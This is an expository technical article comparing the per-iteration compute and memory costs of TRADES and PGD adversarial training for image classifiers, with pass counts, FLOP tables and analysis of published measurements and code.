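# The computing cost of TRADES and PGD adversarial training for large models

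## The two training objectives

Adversarial training makes neural networks more resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes to their input. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. During training, a search procedure called an attack alters each picture to make the network misclassify it, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network to do better on the altered picture. Because the network keeps changing, the attack has to start again for every batch of pictures, so adversarial training takes many times more computation than ordinary training.

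Two versions of adversarial training have become standard. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks directly on images attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD). This version is called PGD adversarial training, or PGD-AT. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed TRADES, which trains on the clean image and adds a penalty when the attack changes the prediction. Both are still common baselines. For example, the experiments in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) add a new network component to models trained each way. Adversarial training has long been criticized for the amount of computation it requires. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, write that the repeated gradient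 computations severely limit its use on large datasets and deep networks.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that lies very close to one the network classifies correctly, and that the network nevertheless gets wrong. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, a report on a software library of attacks, credits the discovery to Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give a formal definition. Suppose a classifier computes a score $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score, and suppose it correctly puts the image $x$ in class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

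$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \varepsilon, \qquad z \in \mathcal{D},$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance, $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of valid images.

Most work on PGD-AT and TRADES takes $d$ to be the largest change to any single pixel value, known as the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so the usual budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets the attacker move each value up or down by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The attacker may change all the values at once. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can change 3,072 values.

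Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker may also leave the image unchanged. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100% and the best earlier robust accuracy at just over 70%.

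Researchers can't check every perturbed image within the allowed limit, so they run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A weak attack therefore overstates the network's robustness. Croce and Hein attributed part of this problem to PGD's fixed step size and to the loss whose gradient it follows, which goes flat when the network is extremely confident. For one published defence, almost every entry of the gradient was rounded to exactly zero. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, made the attack work again.

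Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning: two variants of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, an attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack has been the usual test ever since, but its results are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. The survey in *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a later attack that beat it on 16 of 20 defended models. The leaderboard that Zhang, Yu and colleagues keep for their released CIFAR-10 model shows 56.61% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and 53.08% under AutoAttack.

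### Forward passes, backward passes and FLOPs

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and applies a simple function to the result, such as replacing negative values with zero. A forward pass runs an image through all the layers to produce the output, which for a classifier is one probability per class. A loss function turns the output into a single number that is larger when the prediction is worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$ and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

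A backward pass computes gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each number inside the network. It starts at the loss and moves towards the image one layer at a time, computing a gradient for each layer's weights and another for its input. The input gradient is then used to compute the gradients for the preceding layer. Ordinary training uses the weight gradients to shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and this shift is called the weight update. Attacks such as PGD carry the input gradients all the way back to the pixels and use them to change the image in a way that raises the loss.

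The standard unit of computation is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of How To Scale Your Model, an online guide to training large models, counts $2NPM$ FLOPs for multiplying an N × P matrix by a P × M matrix, since each of the $NPM$ products needs one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes $4NPM$ FLOPs because it does two matrix multiplications of the same size, one for each kind of gradient. A plain layer with a million weights therefore takes about 2 million FLOPs per input in the forward pass and 4 million in the backward pass.

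The two-to-one ratio of backward to forward FLOPs is a rule of thumb. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla, puts the possible range at 1:1 to 3:1. The first layer, for example, has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to, so in ordinary training it can skip half the work of the backward pass. For deep networks with large batches, their analysis gives a ratio close to 2:1. Their measurements broadly agree, after correcting for some operations that their profiling software miscounted. FLOP counts do not depend on the hardware, but they do not fully determine running time, because a computer also spends time moving data.

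### PGD adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues framed robust training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $f_\theta(x)$ for its vector of class probabilities on the image $x$. The label $y$ is the correct class, $\mathcal{D}$ now stands for the distribution of labelled images, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The perturbation $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the image, with no entry larger than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude. The inner maximisation is a search for the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the outer minimisation is a search for weights that keep the loss low under those changes.

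No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. PGD approximates it by taking $K$ small uphill steps from a random starting point within the budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big( x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{t}} L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_{x^t}L$ has one entry per pixel value, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original image; implementations also keep values within the valid pixel range. (Mądry and colleagues describe the procedure as descent on the *negative* loss, which explains the odd name for a method that climbs.)

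Under the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues use, $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $\alpha = 2/255$ and $K = 10$, the attack can change a pixel value of 100 to anything between 92 and 108. If the random start is 95 and the gradient stays positive, the value climbs through 97, 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107 in the first six steps. The seventh step would reach 109, but the projection cuts it to 108, and the value stays there for the last three steps. The attack updates the other 3,071 values in the same way and in parallel, though their gradients can change sign as the image changes.

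Mądry and colleagues found evidence that ten such steps are enough, even though the loss surface has many separate peaks and a short climb could easily end on a low one. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The loss also levelled off after a few steps. They conjectured from this that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. The failures that Croce and Hein later documented show that the conjecture does not hold for every network, but PGD is still the attack used for training.

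After the attack produces an image $x'$, PGD-AT updates the weights with an ordinary training step on $x'$ and the original label $y$, using the loss $L(f_\theta(x'), y)$. It does not use the clean image in this step. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, so people who want robust models have reason to train large ones.

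### TRADES

PGD-AT has a single term for everything, and hence no dial for deciding how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues set out to build one. They began with two classes, labelled $Y = +1$ and $Y = -1$, and a network that outputs one score $f(X)$ whose sign is the prediction. The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the probability that the sign is wrong on a clean input. The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the probability that it is wrong somewhere within $\varepsilon$ of the input. This can come about in two ways. Either the network already misclassifies the clean input, or it gets the clean input right but a decision boundary, where the score crosses zero, runs within $\varepsilon$ of it. The probability of the latter is the boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$. The two cases cannot overlap, so

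$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

A toy example from the same paper shows that reducing one of the two parts can increase the other. Inputs are spread evenly along a line, and the correct label alternates every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has a natural error of zero, but every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%, but it has no boundaries, so its robust error is also 50%.

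Neither error is something gradient descent can minimise directly, because each counts mistakes and a count has no useful slope. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced both with smoother quantities that bound them from above. With the hinge loss $\phi(u) = \max\{1-u, 0\}$ their theorem reads

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \big[\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big] + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big),$$

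where $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is the average of $\phi(f(X)Y)$, a star marks the lowest value any classifier could reach, and $\lambda$ is any positive number. The bracket takes care of natural error. As for the last term, if a boundary runs within $\varepsilon$ of $X$, then some nearby $X'$ has a score that is zero or of the opposite sign. The product $f(X)f(X')$ is then zero or negative and the hinge loss is at least 1, so on average the term is at least as large as the boundary error. The label $Y$ does not appear in it. What matters is whether the network agrees with itself.

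Zhang and colleagues tested the bound on images of handwritten 1s and 3s, a task where ordinary training makes almost no mistakes. The right side exceeded the left by 0.006 to 0.007, a difference they called very small. It is small in absolute terms, but the left side was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the true value.

For more than two classes, they replaced $\phi$ with a multi-class loss and turned $1/\lambda$ into a multiplier in front of the second term. They call this extension a heuristic, and the theorem does not cover it. The multiplier is now generally written $\beta$, and the objective in common use is

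$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big) \Big].$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a model's prediction $p$ on a clean input and its prediction $q$ on the attacked input, it equals $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise.

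The PGD-AT attack increases the cross-entropy on the label, whereas the TRADES attack increases the KL divergence from the clean prediction (Song, He and colleagues, 2019, *Robust Local Features for Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training*). The steps otherwise have the same form, but the starting points differ. Zhang and colleagues explain that the divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, where the gradient is zero, so an attack that began there would never move. TRADES therefore starts by adding a small amount of random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Because the TRADES attack uses the clean prediction instead of the label, it pushes away from a wrong answer when the network misclassifies the clean image, and may well land on the right one. More usefully, the penalty also works on images without labels.

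The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. They used 1 or 6 in their main experiments. Song and colleagues also use 6, and Bartoldson and colleagues use 5. Changing $\beta$ adds no computing time, since it only multiplies a number that the training program has already computed.

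### One image under both objectives

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. On the clean image the network outputs the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and on the attacked image (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so the attack has succeeded. For simplicity, let both objectives face the same attacked image, although their attacks would normally find different ones. The PGD-AT loss depends only on the attacked prediction:

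$$-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92.$$

TRADES starts from the cross-entropy on the clean image, $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$. The divergence between the two predictions is

$$0.8\log\tfrac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.39,$$

and with $\beta = 6$ the total is $0.22 + 6 \times 0.39$, or about 2.58 before rounding the parts. That this is larger than 0.92 means nothing in itself, as the two losses are on different scales.

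Training can lower the TRADES loss by moving the attacked prediction towards the clean one, which is the aim, but also by moving the clean prediction towards the attacked one. If the network gave (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on both images, the divergence would be zero and the loss would fall from 2.58 to 0.92, even though the network would now be wrong with or without an attack. With $\beta = 1$, the original pair of predictions has a loss of about 0.62, which is lower than the 0.92 for being wrong on both images. For this image, the two losses are equal at a $\beta$ of about 1.8. A high $\beta$ can therefore reduce clean accuracy.

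PGD-AT computed its loss of 0.92 from one prediction. TRADES needs two, and because both change with the weights, each weight update requires backpropagating through the network for both. The extra work is trivial for one small image. The question is how much computation the second prediction adds when the model, dataset and attack are all large, and whether the resulting network is enough better to justify it.

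## Counting the passes in one training iteration

With a ten-step attack, a TRADES iteration takes about 17% more computation than a PGD-AT iteration, and with a one-step attack it takes 80% more. TRADES adds the equivalent of four forward passes per training image in both cases, which is a larger percentage increase when the attack is short because the PGD-AT iteration then takes less computation. These figures come from counting the passes through the network in one training iteration, which consists of an attack on a batch of images and the weight update that follows.

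The unit of the count is one forward pass. The number of passes depends only on the training procedure, so the same count works for small and large models, even though the FLOPs in each pass depend on the network.

### The price of an attack step

A backward pass takes about as many FLOPs as one or two forward passes, depending on which gradients the program computes. A weight update requires both the weight gradients and the input gradients. Each kind takes about as many FLOPs as one forward pass, so the backward pass takes about as many as two.

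An attack doesn't change the weights, so it can skip the weight gradients, and its backward pass takes only as much compute as a forward pass. Each attack step runs one forward pass to get the loss at the current image and one backward pass to find which way to move each pixel value, so it takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

The rest of the step adds negligible computation. Taking signs, adding the step and projecting the result back into the permitted range take a handful of operations for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. By contrast, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, put one forward pass through WideResNet-28-10 at 10.5 billion FLOPs. WideResNets are the usual image classifiers in this field, and the 28 and 10 in the name give the network's depth and width.

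An attack step can be computed with almost no extra work. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) describes a method that extends the backward pass of a weight update to the pixels, so that the same pass also yields the attack's gradient. This works only once per update. The paper acknowledges that several attack steps on the same image need several backward passes, because each step needs the gradient at the point where the previous step ended. A standard K-step attack therefore takes 2K passes (K forward and K backward), and the steps have to run one after another.

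### From 3 passes to 27

Ordinary training costs 3 per image: a forward pass at 1 and a full backward pass at 2. PGD-AT does the same on the attacked image, after spending 2K on the attack, so its total is

$$C_{\text{PGD-AT}} = 2K + 3.$$

The update can't reuse the last forward pass of the attack, because the attack moves the image once more after that pass.

For TRADES, Bartoldson and colleagues give an itemised count:

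- 1 for a forward pass on the clean image, which gives the prediction that the attack pushes away from
- 2K for the attack steps
- 2 for the forward passes in the loss, one on the clean image and one on the attacked image
- 4 for the backward pass of the loss, which has to go through the network for both images, as if the batch were twice as large

The total is

$$C_{\text{TRADES}} = 2K + 7.$$

The clean prediction appears in both terms of the TRADES loss but needs only one backward pass, because the program adds the gradients from the two terms at the network's output before propagating the sum back.

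With a two-step attack, PGD-AT runs the network forward and back on the starting image, moves the image, then runs forward and back again and moves it a second time, for 4 passes. The weight update adds a forward pass and a full backward pass, which counts as 2, for a total of 7. TRADES begins with a forward pass on the clean image and takes the same two attack steps, for 5 passes. It then runs forward on the clean image again and on the attacked image, which makes 7. The full backward pass through both counts as 4, for a total of 11.

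With ten attack steps, a TRADES iteration takes as much compute as 27 forward passes. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this with PyTorch's FLOP counter and offer the itemised count as an explanation. Ordinary training takes 3, so they describe an adversarial training iteration as needing nine times the compute of a regular one. They trained only with TRADES, so the PGD-AT figure of 23, or 7.7 times ordinary training, is calculated using the same compute per pass.

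The same two formulas give the following costs for other attack lengths.

| Attack steps (K) | PGD-AT, 2K + 3 | TRADES, 2K + 7 | TRADES ÷ PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 1.44 |
| 7 | 17 | 21 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 23 | 27 | 1.17 |

The four extra passes in TRADES all come from the clean image, which PGD-AT never runs through the network. One is the forward pass that gives the attack its target. The weight update uses the other three, one for a forward pass and two for a full backward pass. The number of extra passes doesn't grow with K, so the ratio of TRADES passes to PGD-AT passes is $1 + 4/(2K+3)$, which falls towards 1 as the attack gets longer.

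Attacks on CIFAR-10 commonly use ten steps, so the bottom row of the table is the most relevant to published results. The upper rows matter to anyone who shortens the attack to save computation. Going from ten steps to two reduces the computation for PGD-AT by 70%, from 23 to 7, but for TRADES by only 59%, from 27 to 11. Methods that stop an attack early on some images also save computation under either objective, but by a smaller proportion for TRADES.

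The 17% figure hardly depends on the assumption that a full backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass. Epoch AI's analysis allowed a range from 1 to 3 times. If a full backward pass takes $b$ times the compute of a forward pass, and the attack's backward pass takes half that, PGD-AT takes the equivalent of $K(1+b/2) + 1 + b$ forward passes and TRADES takes $2 + b$ more. At ten steps, the ratio of TRADES to PGD-AT is 1.18 for $b = 1$ and 1.17 for $b = 3$. At one step, it varies slightly more, from 1.86 to 1.77.

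### Equal budgets and larger models

Since an attack step costs 2 and TRADES costs 4 more than PGD-AT, the difference is worth exactly two attack steps:

$$2(K+2) + 3 = 2K + 7.$$

Ten-step TRADES takes as much computation per iteration as twelve-step PGD-AT, and eight-step TRADES takes as much as ten-step PGD-AT. Ten-step PGD-AT could run for about 117 epochs (passes through the training set) with the computation that ten-step TRADES needs for 100. A comparison that gives both objectives the same number of steps and epochs therefore gives TRADES somewhat more computation.

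The compute ratio between TRADES and PGD training does not depend on the size of the model or the dataset. The FLOPs of a whole training run equal the number of passes times the FLOPs in a forward pass times the number of images processed. The last two factors are the same for both objectives, so they cancel.

Debenedetti and colleagues give figures for two WideResNets. WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million parameters and needs 10.5 billion FLOPs for a forward pass. WideResNet-70-16 has 266 million parameters and needs 77.6 billion. With a ten-step attack, the compute per image is as follows.

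| Network | PGD-AT | TRADES | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 242 billion FLOPs | 284 billion | 42 billion | 1.17 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1,785 billion FLOPs | 2,095 billion | 310 billion | 1.17 |

Over one epoch of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the difference is about $2.1 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs for the smaller network and $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ for the larger. Debenedetti and colleagues added a million synthetic images to the training set in some runs. If every epoch covered all the images, this would multiply both differences by 21 and leave the ratio at 1.17.

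A constant percentage can still be a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than $10^{21}$ FLOPs to train their most robust model. Four passes in every 27 is about 15% of that, or $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, which is enough to train WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 about a hundred times, using ten-step TRADES for 100 epochs each time.

The cancellation holds for FLOPs but may not hold for training hours, because TRADES has to keep intermediate values for two images in memory during the weight update. On a large model, that can change how fast the hardware runs.

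### Lower published ratios

Debenedetti and colleagues report a smaller difference between TRADES and PGD-AT. They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, varying the loss, the network, the number of attack steps and the amount of data, and recorded the FLOPs of each run. On WideResNet-28-10, TRADES used 1.3 times as many FLOPs per epoch as PGD-AT with a one-step attack, and 1.08 times as many with a ten-step attack. They attribute the difference to one extra forward pass, which makes up a smaller share of the computation as the number of attack steps increases.

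Part of the disagreement with the 2K + 7 count comes from how they estimated the attack's compute. The DeepSpeed Flops Profiler they used could count only forward passes, so they assumed that every backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. This ratio is reasonable for a weight update but too high for an attack that computes only input gradients. Under their assumption, an attack step is equivalent to 3 forward passes instead of 2, and PGD-AT to 3K + 3.

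*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives a common rule of thumb that adversarial training with a T-step attack takes T + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training. The rule is exact if each attack step takes as much compute as an ordinary training iteration. For ten steps, it gives 11 times the compute of ordinary training, compared with 7.7 times if the attack skips computing the weight gradients.

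However, counting each attack step as 3 passes does not fully explain the reported ratios of 1.3 at one step and 1.08 at ten. On that count, PGD-AT would take 6 passes with one attack step and 33 with ten. If TRADES added one forward pass, the totals would be 7 and 34, and the ratios would be only 1.17 and 1.03. With all four extra passes in the full TRADES count, the totals would be 10 and 37, and the ratios would be 1.67 and 1.12. The reported ratios fall between the two sets of estimates.

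A ratio of 1.3 at one step implies 1.8 extra forward passes, and a ratio of 1.08 at ten steps implies 2.6. The extra work should be the same at both attack lengths, and rounding is too small to explain the difference, so some other formula must have produced the published ratios. The formula $(K+3)/(K+2)$ fits, giving 1.33 and 1.08. It would apply if the profiler had recorded K + 2 passes requiring equal compute for PGD-AT and one more for TRADES. The attack and the weight update account for K + 1 of the passes in PGD-AT. The remaining one might have been a clean forward pass to track accuracy during training, but this is a guess that the description of the setup does not confirm.

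Their verbal explanation also omits most of the extra work. They compare the passes needed to build the attacked image and mention one more for TRADES, which matches the clean prediction used by the attack. They leave out the clean image's part in the weight update, which requires another forward pass and a full backward pass. Any program that trains with the TRADES loss as Zhang and colleagues defined it must do that work at least once. So for a ten-step attack, 1.17 is the better estimate if the attack skips the weight gradients, and 1.12 if it computes them. The 1.08 is probably too low, though all three figures imply a modest difference at this attack length.

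### How the code changes the count

Whether a real training run matches the 2K + 7 count depends on details of the program that are easy to overlook. In the instructions published with their code, Zhang and colleagues tell users to replace the cross-entropy function in an ordinary training loop with `trades_loss`, which runs the whole attack internally. This one-line change raises the count from 3 passes per iteration to 27 or more. People also copy the function, along with any inefficiency in it, into other software. For example, IRT SystemX's *advertrain.dependencies package*, part of a library for adversarial training, includes a version taken from the original repository, with ten attack steps as the default.

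Recomputing the clean prediction at every step of the attack wastes the most computation. The attacked image changes at each step, but the clean image and the weights do not, so the clean prediction stays the same. In Kim's formula for the attack, only the attacked image has a step number. Torchattacks, Kim's software library, accordingly computes the clean prediction once, before the first step, and stores it.

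A widely copied version of the loop computes it again at every step. One example appears in *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1*, a question on the PyTorch discussion forum from a user who was moving TRADES code to a newer version of the library. Each step of that loop runs the network on the attacked image, runs it again on the clean image, and then computes the gradient for the attacked image alone. A step therefore costs 3 instead of 2. The attack costs 3K with no separate clean pass beforehand, and the whole iteration costs

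$$3K + 2 + 4 = 3K + 6.$$

Recomputing the clean prediction at every attack step makes no difference when there is only one step, since the program needs that prediction once in any case. At ten steps it adds nine passes and raises the total from 27 to 36. TRADES then needs 57% more passes than PGD-AT instead of 17% more. The difference also no longer disappears as the attack gets longer, because the ratio of TRADES passes to PGD-AT passes, $(3K+6)/(2K+3)$, never falls below 1.5. The extra passes are redundant unless the network contains some random element, because otherwise it returns the same clean prediction every time.

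PGD-AT code can also waste computation. PyTorch has one command that computes gradients only for specified quantities, and another, `backward`, that by default also computes them for every weight. The forum user's loop and Torchattacks both use the narrower command. The code for *Friendly Adversarial Training* (Jingfeng Zhang, Xilie Xu and colleagues, 2020), a method that stops attacks early, uses `backward` in the PGD attack that tests the finished models. Each attack step therefore takes 3 passes instead of 2, because it computes weight gradients that are never applied. This slows only testing, but in a PGD-AT training loop the same command would raise the total at ten steps from 23 passes to 33.

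Here is how the variants compare for a ten-step attack, with the most efficient form of PGD-AT as the baseline.

| Objective and implementation | Formula | Passes at K = 10 | Relative to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, attack computes input gradients only | 2K + 3 | 23 | 1.00 |
| TRADES, attack and loss share one clean forward pass | 2K + 6 | 26 | 1.13 |
| TRADES, clean prediction computed once for the attack | 2K + 7 | 27 | 1.17 |
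| PGD-AT, attack also computes weight gradients | 3K + 3 | 33 | 1.43 |
| TRADES, clean prediction recomputed at every step | 3K + 6 | 36 | 1.57 |

A carelessly written PGD-AT loop uses more compute than a carefully written TRADES loop, so when two projects report different training compute for the two objectives, the gap may reflect their code more than the objectives. A fair comparison needs the same attack code for both, with the clean prediction stored.

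The count of 26 reflects a reduction that Bartoldson and colleagues suggest. In the standard count, TRADES runs the clean image forward twice, once for the attack and once for the loss. The weights don't change in between, so a program could in principle keep the first result and reuse it for the loss.

Using one clean prediction for both the attack and the loss is harder in many networks because they behave differently during training and testing. WideResNets, for example, contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them. In training mode these layers use the average and spread of the current batch, while in evaluation mode they use running averages collected over earlier batches, so the same weights can give slightly different predictions for the same image. The TRADES version of *Friendly Adversarial Training*, which is based on the original TRADES repository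 according to its code comments, switches the network to training mode after each attack and then computes the clean and attacked predictions for the loss. If the attack ran in evaluation mode, its clean prediction is not the one required for the loss. Sharing a single prediction would mean changing the mode of either the attack or the loss, which could affect the trained model as well as the amount of computation.

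The shared prediction is exact for networks that normalise each image separately and use no random elements. Even then, the program must also store the activations, the intermediate values that each layer produced, because the weight update needs them to send gradients back through the clean forward pass. Torchattacks keeps only the network's final output for the clean image, which is all the attack uses. Sharing the pass would save one pass in 27, or just under 4% of the computation, but the program would have to hold the clean activations in memory through all ten attack steps, in addition to the activations each step stores for the attacked image.

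## Memory and batch size in large models

TRADES roughly doubles the memory needed for activations during the weight update. This seldom matters on a small network, but on a large one it can halve the number of images that fit on a device, and the usual workarounds require extra time or communication. An exact rearrangement of the gradient avoids the doubling, and in favourable cases it needs no extra passes through the network.

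### What a device has to hold

Large networks train on accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), each with a fixed amount of memory. This memory has to hold the parameters, gradients, optimiser state and activations. The optimiser state consists of extra numbers that the update rule keeps for each parameter. Adam, a popular optimiser for large models, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient.

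According to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, training with Adam and mixed precision takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, excluding activations. In mixed precision, the network computes with 16-bit numbers but updates its weights in 32-bit. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) divides the 16 bytes into 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit master copy and 8 for Adam's averages. Some recipes also keep a running average of the weights, which Debenedetti and colleagues note requires a second copy of them. None of this memory depends on the loss function, so it is the same for TRADES and PGD training.

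Activation memory grows with batch size. The forward pass stores activations, and the backward pass uses and then frees them. PGD-AT needs only one set at a time, because each attack step finishes its backward pass before the next step begins, and the weight update processes only the attacked images. A well-written TRADES attack also needs only one set. The TRADES weight update needs two, because Zhang and colleagues' published code combines both loss terms and makes a single backward call, so the activations for the clean and attacked images must both be in memory when that call begins.

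Inefficient code can use even more memory. The attack loop in *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1* runs the clean image with gradient tracking on, so PyTorch stores clean activations that the attack never uses. Memory use then peaks during the attack as well as the update. A program that runs the clean image separately for each term of the loss would hold three sets of activations during the update.

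### A transformer with a billion parameters

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for the activations of a transformer, a network of near-identical layers that treats its input as a sequence of tokens. For an image, the tokens are small square patches. One layer stores about

$$sbh\left(34 + \frac{5as}{h}\right) \text{ bytes},$$

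where $b$ is the number of images, $s$ the number of tokens per image, $h$ the number of values that represent each token, and $a$ the number of attention heads. Attention heads compare every token with every other, which is why the last term grows with the square of $s$. The formula assumes 16-bit activations and ignores small buffers.

A model with 20 layers, $h = 2048$ and $a = 16$ has about $12h^2$ weights per layer, or 1.01 billion in total. An image of 224 × 224 pixels cut into patches of 14 × 14 gives 256 tokens. The bracket then equals 44, so one image takes 23 MB per layer, or 0.46 GB across all layers. The parameters, gradients and optimiser state take 16.1 GB. The totals on a GPU with 80 GB are as follows.

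| Images per device | PGD-AT | TRADES | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 31 GB | 46 GB | 1.48 |
| 64 | 46 GB | 75 GB | 1.65 |
| 128 | 75 GB | 134 GB | 1.79 |

Both objectives fit in memory at up to 69 images per device, so the doubled activation memory of TRADES does not restrict the batch size in that range. From 70 to 138 images, only PGD-AT fits. A bigger model leaves less memory for activations and lowers both limits, but the TRADES limit stays at half the PGD-AT limit because the parameters and optimiser state take up the same amount of memory under both objectives.

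These limits apply to one device, but the batch for each weight update is usually split across several. Bartoldson and colleagues used 1,024 or 2,048 images per update. In the example, a batch of 1,024 would need 8 GPUs with PGD-AT and 16 with TRADES, unless the TRADES program used one of the remedies below.

Reducing the batch size to save memory can lower a model's robustness. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained WideResNet-34-10 with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 at several batch sizes. Going from 128 images to 64 lowered robust accuracy under a ten-step attack from 56.6% to 54.7%, or to 54.9% when they also halved the learning rate. Batches larger than 128 also did worse, so batch size needs tuning, and a memory limit restricts which sizes can be tried.

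### Reported memory figures

Few published measurements compare the memory use of TRADES and PGD adversarial training (PGD-AT) on the same hardware. The clearest comparison is in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024), which lists 4,608 MB for PGD-AT and 4,697 MB for TRADES, about 2% more, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two A100 GPUs.

This is hard to reconcile with the analysis above. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, which at 16 bytes each take up less than 0.2 GB, so activations should account for most of the memory. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) cites 96% as the share of memory that activations and their gradients take up in VGG-16, another image classifier. The pixel-reweighting paper attributes most of its memory use to stored checkpoints, so its totals may not measure the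 peak during the weight update. Both programs might also have reached their peak at another stage, such as testing.

In *Simple Post-Training Robustness Using Test Time Augmentations and Random Forest* (2021), the TRADES ResNets needed a GPU with 48 GB of memory, while the other ResNets trained on one with 11 GB. This is consistent with TRADES doubling the memory for activations, since ordinary training and PGD-AT each hold one set, but the paper does not report measured peaks. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, trained ResNet-18 on a single A100 with batches of 128 under both TRADES and PGD-AT, so the extra memory did not force a smaller batch there.

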